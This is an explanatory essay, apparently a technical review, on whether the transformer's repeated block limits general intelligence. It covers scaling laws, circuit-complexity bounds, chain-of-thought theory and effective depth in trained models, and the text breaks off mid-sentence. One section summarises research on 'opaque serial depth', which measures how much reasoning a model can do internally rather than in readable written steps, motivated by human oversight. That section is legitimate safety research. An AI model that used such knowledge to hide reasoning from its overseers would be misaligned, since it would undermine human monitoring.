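# Is the transformer a bottleneck for general intelligence? What repeating one block across depth and width can and cannot do

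## The repeated block and three meanings of "bottleneck"

The transformer is the neural network design behind almost all current large language models, which write text by predicting it one piece at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. A transformer is a stack of copies of one unit of computation, called a block or layer. Larger models mostly have more blocks, and wider ones. Some researchers suspect that this design limits how capable a model can become, and that general intelligence needs more varied parts. Others think the uniformity is harmless, or even the reason the design scales so well. How far they disagree depends on what each side means by a "bottleneck", which is hard to pin down without knowing what the block does.

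### Inside one block

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up a vector, which is a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. It then adds information about the token's position. From then on, the model works only with these vectors, and every block changes them a little.

A block begins with attention, which carries information between tokens. Learned matrices turn each token's vector into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the model takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token in the text, and divides by the square root of the key length $d_k$. (Without the division, long keys tend to produce very large scores, and training slows down.) The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the average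 of the values under those weights. For all tokens at once:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Suppose a token can draw on only two tokens, with scores 2 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is mostly the first token's value plus a little of the second's. Different text would give different scores, so how information moves between tokens depends on the text. Several attention "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own matrices. In models that generate text, a token may draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, write this restriction as a score of minus infinity for every later position, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

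The feed-forward step then multiplies each token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list, usually of 4d numbers, sets the negative ones to zero (or applies some similar function), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to d numbers. It processes each token separately, with the same weights at every position.

Neither step overwrites the token's vector. Each one adds its output to what is already there. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write block number $l$ in four lines:

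$$a_l=\text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$\hat h_l=h_l+a_l$$
$$m_l=\text{FeedForward}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat h_l))$$
$$h_{l+1}=\hat h_l+m_l$$

Here $h_l$ holds the vectors of all the tokens as they enter the block, $a_l$ is what attention adds, and $m_l$ is what the feed-forward step adds. Norm rescales each vector to a standard size. The 2017 design rescaled after each addition. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) proves that this order produces large gradients near the output when training starts, so training is unstable unless the learning rate starts low and increases gradually. Rescaling before each step, as in the equations above, avoids this problem and gives the "pre-norm" block its name.

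Because every step is an addition, the whole stack of $L$ blocks unrolls into one sum:

$$h_L=h_0+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}(a_l+m_l)$$

This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and blocks affect one another only through it. Halfway through a 50-block model, the channel is crowded, because the feed-forward steps have computed about 100 times as many values per token as the stream has dimensions.

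After the last block, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. One run from bottom to top is called a forward pass. To write a paragraph, the model appends each token it produces to the input and runs the whole stack again.

### Counting parameters, and two kinds of repetition

The size of a transformer follows almost entirely from its width and its number of blocks. Attention has four matrices of d × d numbers (queries, keys, values, and one that recombines the heads), which makes 4d². The feed-forward step has one matrix of d × 4d and one of 4d × d, which makes 8d². A block therefore holds about 12d² parameters, and a model of L blocks has

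$$N\approx 12\,d^2L$$

as Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, work out. Doubling the depth doubles the count. Doubling the width quadruples it.

OpenAI's GPT-3 makes a good check because its dimensions are public. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports 96 blocks and a width of 12,288. Each block therefore has about 1.81 billion parameters, and all 96 together have 173.9 billion. The lookup tables for 50,257 vocabulary entries and 2,048 positions add another 0.64 billion. The total is 174.6 billion, matching the figure in the paper's appendix.

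GPT-3 repeats one block only in a loose sense. Vaswani and colleagues wrote of a stack of "identical layers", but the layers share only a design. Each has its own weights, so training can make block 5 do something quite different from block 60. In GPT-3 even the design varies slightly, since its layers alternate between full attention and a sparser pattern restricted to nearby tokens. A looped transformer repeats in the strict sense, running the same blocks with the same weights several times in one forward pass. An early example is the Universal Transformer, which *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, describes as a combination of self-attention and recurrence.

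If a single block of GPT-3's width were run 96 times, a token would still pass through 96 blocks in sequence, and the forward pass through them would take the same amount of compute, but the blocks would hold 1.81 billion distinct parameters instead of GPT-3's 173.9 billion. The complaint that a transformer "does the same thing over and over" is true of such a looped model by construction, but for an ordinary transformer it is a guess about what training produces, and checking it requires looking inside trained models.

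### Loss, compute and the scaling law

Developers judge a model during training by its loss. At each position in a real text, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A loss of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among e² ≈ 7.4 equally likely tokens.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to reduce the loss. A forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many operations. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so training compute is C ≈ 6ND for N parameters and D training tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations, again matching the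 published figure.

How does loss depend on N and D? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the loss, not the number of blocks. They interpret E as the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The N term is the penalty for finite model size, and the D term is the penalty for finite training. Their published constants were inaccurate because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a graph in the original paper and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

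Hoffmann and colleagues compared two models trained with the same compute: Gopher, with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 0.18 above the floor E (0.05 from size and 0.13 from data), and Chinchilla's is 0.16 above it (0.08 from each). Chinchilla also beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The best balance in this fit is around 20 tokens per parameter.

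In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found the formula accurate in the middle of its range but wrong by several percent for models trained on far too much or too little data for their size. The formula treats the effects of size and data as independent, but in their measurements, increasing both together helped more than it predicts. Raising the sum of the last two terms to a fitted power k removes most of the error.

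The scaling law leaves open whether transformers have a ceiling. Depth and width enter it only through the parameter count N, so a deep, narrow model and a shallow, wide one with the same N get the same predicted loss. The law also implies that a large enough transformer with enough data gets arbitrarily close to E, but this doesn't prove that the architecture has no limit, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E to transformers alone. If every transformer had some permanent shortfall, the fit would include it in E, and nobody could tell it apart from the randomness of text. Loss is also an average, so a skill that matters for one token in ten thousand barely changes it.

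### What would count as general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a usable definition of general intelligence: matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It splits this into ten equally weighted domains taken from research on human intelligence tests: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. It leaves out physical skills and specialised professional know-how. In October 2025 it scored GPT-5 at 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. The scores are too old to describe current systems, but they show how good results in nine domains could obscure a missing ability in the tenth.

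*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using humans as the standard. It argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and proposes speed of adaptation to new tasks as the better measure. That may well be the right goal for the field. But human adults already exist, so when judging an architecture, the claim that transformers lack something adults have is at least definite. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that the definition does not state whether performance that depends on prompting is enough. A similar ambiguity affects transformers, which people now use with written reasoning, tools and stored notes. It seems fairest to count the whole system. Otherwise we would mistake a limit on one forward pass for a limit on intelligence, even where a second pass gets around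 it.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

"The transformer is a bottleneck" can mean that transformers *cannot compute* something general intelligence requires. This is a claim about expressivity, meaning which functions an architecture could compute with some setting of its weights. For inputs of any one length, a big enough network can store all the answers in a lookup table, so the claim has to be that no single model of fixed size gets the task right at every input length. Establishing that takes a proof, because however many training runs fail, some untried setting of the weights might work.

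Proofs about transformers also depend on how accurately they model a transformer. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) checked seven theories against experiments on 19 kinds of task. Theories in which each attention head picks out exactly one position imply that transformers cannot tell whether a string of bits has more ones than zeros. But small transformers learned to do this from strings of 8 to 32 bits, and still succeeded on much longer ones. Real attention averages over positions, which these theories leave out.

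A weaker claim is that suitable weights exist but *training does not find them*. Theorems about expressivity cannot settle this claim. Training must fail if no suitable weights exist, but it can also fail when they do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, calls the ability of transformers to approximate almost anything "a possibility result, not a training guarantee".

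The standard example is parity, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The best-known upper bound on what a transformer can compute does not rule out parity. Yet the small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained failed to fit even their training examples, which points to an obstacle in optimisation. One explanation, which they take from Hahn and Rofin, is that flipping any single bit changes the answer. Functions that sensitive correspond to sharp, isolated low points of the training loss, which gradual adjustment of the weights tends to miss. The mismatch between theory and training extends beyond parity. The theory behind the upper bound leaves 17 of the 19 tasks open to transformers, but its classification matched what the small models learned on only 10 of the 19.

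Only training experiments can provide evidence of a training bottleneck, and their results apply only to the recipes tested. Altabaa and colleagues found that how a model encodes token positions strongly affects whether it can handle inputs longer than its training inputs, and that different tasks need different encodings. A failure under one recipe is therefore a reason to try another before concluding that the block is the cause.

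The last claim is that transformers can do a task, and training finds a solution, but they need too many parameters or too much data, compute or time. What counts as too much depends on the budget or on a rival design, so the natural evidence is a comparison in which both designs get the same resources. Occasionally a proof is enough. Altabaa and colleagues describe a family of retrieval tasks, indexed by a number m, that one ordinary attention head solves with a width proportional to m. If attention can only take unweighted averages, the necessary width grows roughly as 2^m at fixed depth and precision. Both designs can do every task in the family, but 2^m is already about a trillion at m = 40, so the second design becomes impossible to build in practice.

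Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. By the operation counts of Kaplan and colleagues, these comparisons take as much computation as the rest of the forward pass once the text is about 12d tokens long, where d is the model's width. For a model of GPT-3's width, that is roughly 147,000 tokens, which is far more than the 2,048 GPT-3 was built for but only about the length of a long novel.

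## What a fixed number of layers can compute, and what writing out steps adds

GPT-3 passes every token through 96 blocks, whether the prompt is a greeting or a page of algebra. Each block updates all the tokens in parallel but needs the output of the previous block, so the number of blocks limits how many operations the model can do in sequence before it produces the next token. A longer prompt adds a lot of parallel work but only a few sequential steps. Whether this limit holds the model back depends on the task, because some tasks that seem to need many sequential steps can be done in fewer.

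### Five objects and 1,024 swaps

Suppose five objects are in a row, and a list gives 1,024 instructions like "swap the objects in places 2 and 5". The obvious way to find where each object ends up is to combine the swaps from left to right into one overall rearrangement. That takes 1,023 steps, and each step depends on the result of the one before it.

A faster method is possible because two consecutive swaps can be combined without knowing where the objects are. For example, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 always gives the same three-way rotation. Combining the 1,024 swaps in pairs gives 512 rearrangements, combining those in pairs gives 256, and after 10 rounds a single rearrangement remains. This still takes 1,023 combinations (512 + 256 + ... + 1), but those within a round are independent, so the longest chain of dependent steps is only 10.

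In principle, a transformer can carry out each round in about one block. Five objects have 120 possible rearrangements, so a table for combining any two has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. GPT-3's feed-forward step, with 49,152 hidden values, is large enough to hold this table. In the first round, attention fetches the previous swap for each token, and the feed-forward step looks up the combined result, so each token holds the effect of two swaps. In the next round, attention fetches the vector two places back, so each token holds the effect of four swaps. The number doubles each round, so after 10 rounds the last token holds the effect of all 1,024.

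Alternatively, the model can write down the current order after every swap. Each forward pass then reads the last order and the next swap, and writes the new order as one token. Each pass only has to apply one swap because the text stores the result of the earlier ones, but the model needs 1,024 passes to get through them all.

Ten rounds cover 1,024 swaps, and twenty cover about a million. But for any fixed number of blocks, some lists are too long for the pairing method. Could a better method handle lists of every length with the same number of blocks?

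### Threshold circuits and the class TC0

Complexity theorists study questions like this with circuits, which are networks of simple gates without loops. Each gate computes one bit from input bits or the outputs of earlier gates, and the last gate outputs yes or no. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures time if each gate runs as soon as its inputs are ready. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a method that handles inputs of any length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n.

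TC0 is the class of problems that such a family can decide when its depth stays constant as n grows and its size grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, each with any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Without majority gates the class is AC0, which is provably smaller.

One simple procedure must also generate all the circuits in the family. Otherwise a family could solve problems that no algorithm can solve. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding from an input of length n whether the nth computer program ever halts. A family could do this by having the right answer built into the circuit for each length.

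In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with a fixed number of blocks and "log precision" can decide only problems in TC0. Log precision means that each number inside the model has a bit length proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input text. This is enough to store a position in the text. The theorem assumes that the model answers in a single forward pass, without writing out any steps first.

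The proof translates the transformer into a circuit by building a small circuit for each operation and then connecting them, a general method that Kolaitis and Sengupta describe. The hardest operation is attention's average, which adds up n numbers of about log n bits each. Constant-depth circuits can do this with majority gates but not without them. Each block therefore becomes a constant-depth circuit, and a stack of L blocks is L times as deep, which is still constant because L is fixed.

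Precision affects what a fixed-depth transformer can compute more than width does. A token that attends equally to n others gives each of them a weight of 1/n, which is too small to represent with a fixed number of bits once n is large enough. Transformers with constant precision therefore stay within AC0, which does not contain majority. Real models use fixed formats such as 16 bits, but small transformers still learn majority on strings of realistic length, so log precision is the more useful idealisation. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that fixed-depth transformers with log precision stay in TC0 even if their width grows as a power of n.

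TC0 is not a class of trivial problems. Multiplying two long numbers and sorting a list are both in it.

### Why five objects, and why depth of log n is enough

Whether TC0 contains swap tracking depends on the number of objects. With two objects, the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd, and TC0 contains this parity problem. Three or four objects can also be tracked in constant depth, because their rearrangements break down into a few stages of simple counting. This breakdown fails with five objects. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates can decide in depth proportional to log n. Allowing only swaps doesn't make the problem easier, since a few swaps can produce any rearrangement.

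TC0 lies inside NC1. If a fixed-depth transformer could track five objects through lists of any length, the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so the claim that fixed-depth transformers cannot track five objects through such lists depends on that conjecture.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers can solve every task that requires tracking a fixed number of states if their depth grows with log n, using a pairing method like the one above. These transformers can also decide whether a route connects two points in a network by doubling the distance they cover each round. Once the model has computed which points lie within 8 steps of each other, one more round gives those within 16. The added blocks can reuse the same weights. In experiments with small transformers, the depth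 at which training succeeded grew with input length about as the theory predicts.

So the shortage of depth, on this task, is mild. Doubling the list costs one more round.

### Limits that need no conjecture

Some limits on a single forward pass are certain. TC0 lies inside LOGSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n. By a classical theorem, computers with more memory can solve more problems, and it follows that no fixed-depth, log-precision transformer can determine in one pass which player can force a win from every position of the board game Hex on boards of every size. People can't do this either, so the limit has little bearing on general intelligence.

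*Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) studies a task in which the input describes L functions as lookup tables, and the model has to apply them one after another to a starting value. The paper proves that a model with L blocks, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, can do this only if its width grows as some power of n, the number of input tokens. With one more block, an exponentially smaller width is enough. The proof relies on no unproven assumptions, but the power of n in the bound shrinks as L grows, so the result doesn't rule out any realistic width for a model with dozens of blocks.

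Their proof depends on the order of the text. The model computes each token's vector without information about later tokens, so if the lookup tables come in an unhelpful order, it cannot use the early tokens to prepare the part that the answer will depend on. This argument fails for an encoder, where every token can attend to all the others. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that lower bounds for encoders would imply new lower bounds for a type of constant-depth circuit, which "would be a technical breakthrough".

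### Has the wave of AI proofs settled the conjecture?

Whether TC0 differs from NC1 still appears to be an open question, even after AI systems solved many open problems in complexity theory in 2026. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed even the weaker question of whether TC0 differs from PTIME, the problems solvable in polynomial time, as unsolved. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems, by the count in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the theoretical results in that release, including a proof that randomness adds no power to computation in logarithmic memory. None of the listed titles is a separation of TC0 from NC1.

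In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that computing the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. The result does not transfer to TC0 circuits, because they work on individual bits, while the circuits in the theorem can only add and multiply. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on December 3 that P versus NP was also open, and that it was unknown whether the new proofs had any bearing on it. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave TC0 versus NC1 undecided, because both classes lie inside P.

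Experts disagree about how soon such lower bounds will come. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow predicts that he will not live to see a proof of P ≠ NP. He points out that a proof would have to show, among other things, that no set of neural network weights can solve a problem such as finding large groups of mutual friends in a social network. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, feels that a proof "is not far" after OpenAI proved a lower bound for matrix multiplication, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

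The limit on tracking five objects rests on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, and conjectures in this field can turn out to be false. In October, OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that a basic logic puzzle, 3-SAT, takes exponential time in the worst case, as Moon reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026). Problems that seem to need long chains of steps also sometimes don't. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, describes a June proof by five researchers about pairing up two groups of people when only some pairs are acceptable. They showed that many processors working in parallel can solve this in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of people, which had been an open question since the 1980s. Neither result shows that TC0 equals NC1.

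### What written steps add

In an ordinary transformer, only a written token carries information from the top of the stack back to the bottom, where the next forward pass can start from it. Each token can carry only a little information. Google's open Gemma 3 models, for example, have a vocabulary of 262,144 = 2¹⁸ tokens, so one written token carries at most 18 bits, while even the smallest of the four Gemma 3 models considered below has 1,152 numbers in each token's vector. Eighteen bits are enough for the five objects, because 7 bits can distinguish their 120 orders.

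How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the input length n. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results.

If the number of written steps grows only as log n, a log-precision model still cannot compute anything outside TC0. With a fixed vocabulary, the number of different texts of length log n is only a power of n, so a circuit can check all of them in parallel, find the one the model would write, and output its answer. For an input of 1,024 tokens, writing ten tokens is therefore much weaker than running ten extra rounds through the blocks, each of which updates the vectors of all 1,024 tokens.

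A linear number of steps lets a transformer compute every function that takes linear time, including the order of the five objects after any list of swaps. The best known upper bound on what it can compute with that many steps is quadratic time. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can decide exactly the problems in PTIME. With no limit on the number of steps, they can compute anything a computer can.

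The proofs have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each written token records one step of the machine. The tape itself appears nowhere in the text, so the model has to work out which symbol is under the head. It does this in stages:

1. Attention adds up all the head's past movements to find its current position.
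2. Attention then looks for the most recent step at which the head was in the same position.
3. The model reads off the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

Some of these theorems make the small idealisation that attention averages over the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest. Svete and colleagues prove that ordinary softmax attention with log precision can reproduce such a model exactly, as long as the sharpness of the softmax can depend on the input length.

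The same results imply minimum lengths for a chain of thought, some of which don't depend on any conjecture. A constant-precision transformer with logarithmically many written steps can still only solve problems in AC0. Parity is provably outside AC0, so such a model needs more steps to compute it. Some problems in PTIME require cubic time, so the quadratic ceiling means that a linear number of steps isn't enough for all of PTIME. For the five objects, the number of written steps has to grow faster than log n, assuming the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1.

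*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives sharper bounds for models in which each attention head attends to only one position. For parity, the number of steps must grow in proportion to the length of the string, so writing down a running answer after each bit is about as short as a chain of thought can get in these models. Real attention heads can average over many positions, so real models may need fewer steps than these bounds suggest.

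Whether a model learns to write the right steps is a separate matter.

### What padding tokens add

Padding tokens are filler, such as a row of dots, added after a model's input in place of useful written steps. The model processes them all in the same forward pass, so a thousand of them add a thousand positions where it can compute but no serial steps.

Padding tokens can still be useful. Ordinary attention compares about n² pairs of tokens, so it is poorly suited to a task that involves triples. For example, finding out whether any three numbers in a list of 1,000 add up to zero by trying every combination means checking about 166 million triples. With that many padding tokens, each could fetch and check one triple, all at the same time.

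Svete and colleagues show that transformers with a fixed number of blocks and logarithmic precision can solve exactly the problems in TC0 when the number of filler tokens may grow as any power of n. Without padding, TC0 is only an upper limit on what they can solve. In their analysis, adding width, raising precision above logarithmic, or changing the type of attention makes no difference to what padded transformers can solve, as long as each token's vector has enough bits to identify its position.

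If the padded model runs its blocks a number of times proportional to log n, it can solve every problem in the corresponding class of log-depth threshold circuits. This class contains NC1 and therefore the five-object task. If the model runs its blocks only a fixed number of times, no amount of padding would let it solve that task unless TC0 equals NC1.

### Counting the serial steps of a real model

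Complexity classes ignore constant factors, so we can't use them to find how deep a particular model is. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to calculate that depth. They work on AI safety at Google DeepMind and are concerned with oversight. If a model can do only a limited amount of serial reasoning internally, it has to write the rest down, where people can read it.

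Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between two readable points, such as written tokens. The count uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the model, where the size limit excludes giant lookup tables. Adding, multiplying or comparing two numbers counts as one step, and so does applying a function such as a square root to one number. Adding up d numbers takes log₂ d steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs.

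The smallest model in their analysis, Gemma 3 1B, has 26 blocks and a width of 1,152. Adding up 1,152 numbers takes 11 steps. Most of the blocks attend only to a window of 512 tokens, and the longest chain through one of these adds up as follows:

| Part of the block | Serial steps |
|---|---|
| Four normalisations, 17 steps each | 68 |
| Attention over 512 tokens | 71 |
| Feed-forward step | 28 |
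| Two additions to the residual stream | 2 |
| **Total** | **169** |

There are 22 such blocks. The other four attend to the whole text, up to 32,768 tokens, and take 181 steps each. All 26 blocks together take 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 = 4,442 steps. Looking up the input token, applying a final normalisation and computing the output scores add 48 steps, for a total of 4,490.

For the larger Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 6,206 steps (4B), 8,754 (12B) and 11,662 (27B). The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the serial depth. All four figures are upper bounds, since someone might find a shallower circuit for the same function. An automated version of the method, which misses some simplifications, gives results about 28% higher.

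The five-object task needs a sequence of steps that each fetch a vector and then look something up. Each block provides one such step, so Gemma 3 1B has 26 steps for this task. The total of 4,490 is not the number of reasoning steps available, because much of it goes into adding up long lists of numbers.

The figures also depend on what counts as one operation. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single step. For a standard transformer with L blocks, width d and a text of S tokens, they get approximately

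$$\text{depth}\approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

For Gemma 3 27B this gives about 5,300 steps, less than half the other figure, so only numbers from the same method are comparable. The total depends mainly on the number of blocks, because width and text length appear only inside logarithms. Doubling the number of blocks doubles the total, while doubling the width adds four steps per block.

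By this formula, GPT-3 (2020) has a depth of about 8,100, more than Gemma 3 27B (2025). Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown little in recent years, and that no open model with a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. OpenAI has not published the designs of its recent models, but its chief scientist says the depth of its current ones, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers have mostly increased serial computation by having models write more.

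Both measures have limitations. The formula doesn't fit every design. The definition used by Sheffield and colleagues gives a high value for one recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because of long chains of operations that do very little computing, and they consider this a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many feed-forward networks, are shallower than ordinary ones, but their comparison exaggerates the effect of the experts. Their example has a depth of 4,096, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B by the same automated count. It also has 28 blocks instead of 48, and they calculated its depth for a text of only 512 tokens.

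### Do theorems about endless inputs apply to finite models?

Theorems about TC0 describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Strictly speaking, they don't rule out any function for a model that reads at most 32,768 tokens, because a large enough lookup table can compute any function on inputs of bounded length.

One answer is that a lookup table of unlimited size is no more realistic than an unlimited input. There are 10 possible swaps of five objects, so a table of every list of 1,024 swaps would have 10¹⁰²⁴ entries. A model of realistic size has to compute the result instead, and the theorems describe how the resources needed to do that grow with the length of the input.

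But for the five objects the objection is largely right. If each swap takes up one token, the longest list that Gemma 3 1B can read needs 15 rounds of pairing, and the model has 26 blocks. GPT-3's 2,048 tokens require 11 rounds, so its 96 blocks are enough even if every round takes eight. The theorem that a fixed stack eventually fails may well be true of these models, but they reach their limit on input length before the task needs more depth than they have. If one of them gets such a task wrong in a single pass, the more likely explanation is that training did not find the pairing method. The small experiments described earlier also found a mismatch between theory and learned behaviour, which is another reason not to read these classes as predictions about trained models.

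The theory matters more for tasks without a shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, which means choosing the best course of action when each action leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. Computers can solve this in polynomial time, but under widely held conjectures no circuit of reasonable size can solve it with depth proportional to log n. Pairing doesn't help with such a task. If an instance takes a thousand dependent steps, a stack of 26 or 96 blocks is too shallow, and instances of that length do occur in practice. A chain of thought can supply the missing steps, though each token written requires a forward pass.

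## What additional layers do in trained models

The pairing method for tracking swaps works only if each round builds on the one before. A model with 80 blocks has room for about 80 rounds, but nothing in training forces it to use its blocks that way. Later blocks might just make small, separate corrections to an answer earlier ones have mostly worked out. A trained model's effective depth is the part of its depth whose results later computation builds on, and it can be well below the number of blocks.

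### Skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues looked for this in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 blocks. They ran it on school maths problems, then ran it again with one block switched off, so that the residual stream passed that point unchanged. Suppose block $l$ adds $u_l$ to the stream in the normal run and $\bar u_l$ when an earlier block is missing. The effect of the missing block on block $l$ is then

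$$\frac{\lVert u_l-\bar u_l\rVert}{\lVert u_l\rVert}$$

A value near 0 means that block $l$ does the same thing either way. The reported value is the largest over all tokens and problems, so that a block the model needs only occasionally would still show up.

Skipping a block in the first half strongly changed what later blocks did. Skipping one in the second half changed later blocks much less but altered the model's predictions about as much as skipping an early one, so the late blocks seem to contribute largely independently of one another. The size of each block's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle and rises again only in the last few blocks. Most blocks before the midpoint partly cancel what is already in the stream, while those after it mostly reinforce it.

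They then skipped a block only for the tokens up to some position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping blocks in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. This is partly due to the design, since block 75's output for one token can reach later tokens only through attention in the five blocks above it. But a block just past the middle has almost 40 blocks above it, and skipping it also had little effect. The test also leaves out the effect that late blocks have when a model writes text, where they help choose the next token and every later token can attend to that choice.

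Models did not rely more on later blocks when problems were harder. Csordás and colleagues computed a "depth score", the average block number weighted by how much each block affects later tokens. The score stayed flat as maths problems got harder and as questions required chaining together more facts. In another test, they replaced one token's vector with an uninformative average at a chosen block. All the terms in a sum mattered until about the middle of the model, and then none did. If the model worked through the sum in order, the later terms should have stayed important until later blocks.

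They also compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 blocks, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's vectors from the smaller one's. The predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, so the middle of one model corresponds to the middle of the other. This suggests that the deeper model spreads a similar computation over more, smaller steps.

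The samples are small. Most of the results come from 10 problems, the depth scores from 20 problems per difficulty level, and the linear maps from a single pair of models. Qwen 3 32B also behaved differently from the other models. Its early blocks barely build on one another's results from earlier tokens. It starts combining those results at around block 40, and from then on nearly everything computed earlier seems to matter.

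### Effective depth across model sizes

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied these methods to twelve models based on Qwen2.5, with 28 to 64 blocks, and quantified the result with three measures. The first finds the block at which the updates switch from cancelling the stream to reinforcing it. The other two use the "logit lens", which applies the model's output matrix to the stream at an intermediate block to get the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Each uses a different criterion to find where this early prediction starts to resemble the final one.

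On school maths problems, the three measures place the transition at blocks 16, 22 and 23 out of 28 in a 1.5B model, and at blocks 46, 57 and 59 out of 64 in the 32B base model. The transition comes at a similar or slightly higher fraction of total depth in the larger model, so its effective depth exceeds the smaller model's entire depth. By these measures, adding blocks increases both effective depth and the number of blocks that only refine.

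The fraction hardly changed across everyday-language questions, school maths and competition problems. It also didn't increase in versions of the models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of thought. These versions therefore probably reason better because they write more text, while each forward pass works much as before.

But the measures differ on how much depth goes unused. In the 32B model, one places the transition 73% of the way up and another places it at 94%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable. For example, their results list a 1.5B model's guess as settling at block 1, but a closely related model's guess as settling at block 22.

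### Does the loss fall as 1/depth?

The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues has a single term for model size. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, split it into one term for width and one for depth. Using about 200 data points reconstructed from the Chinchilla experiments, they fitted

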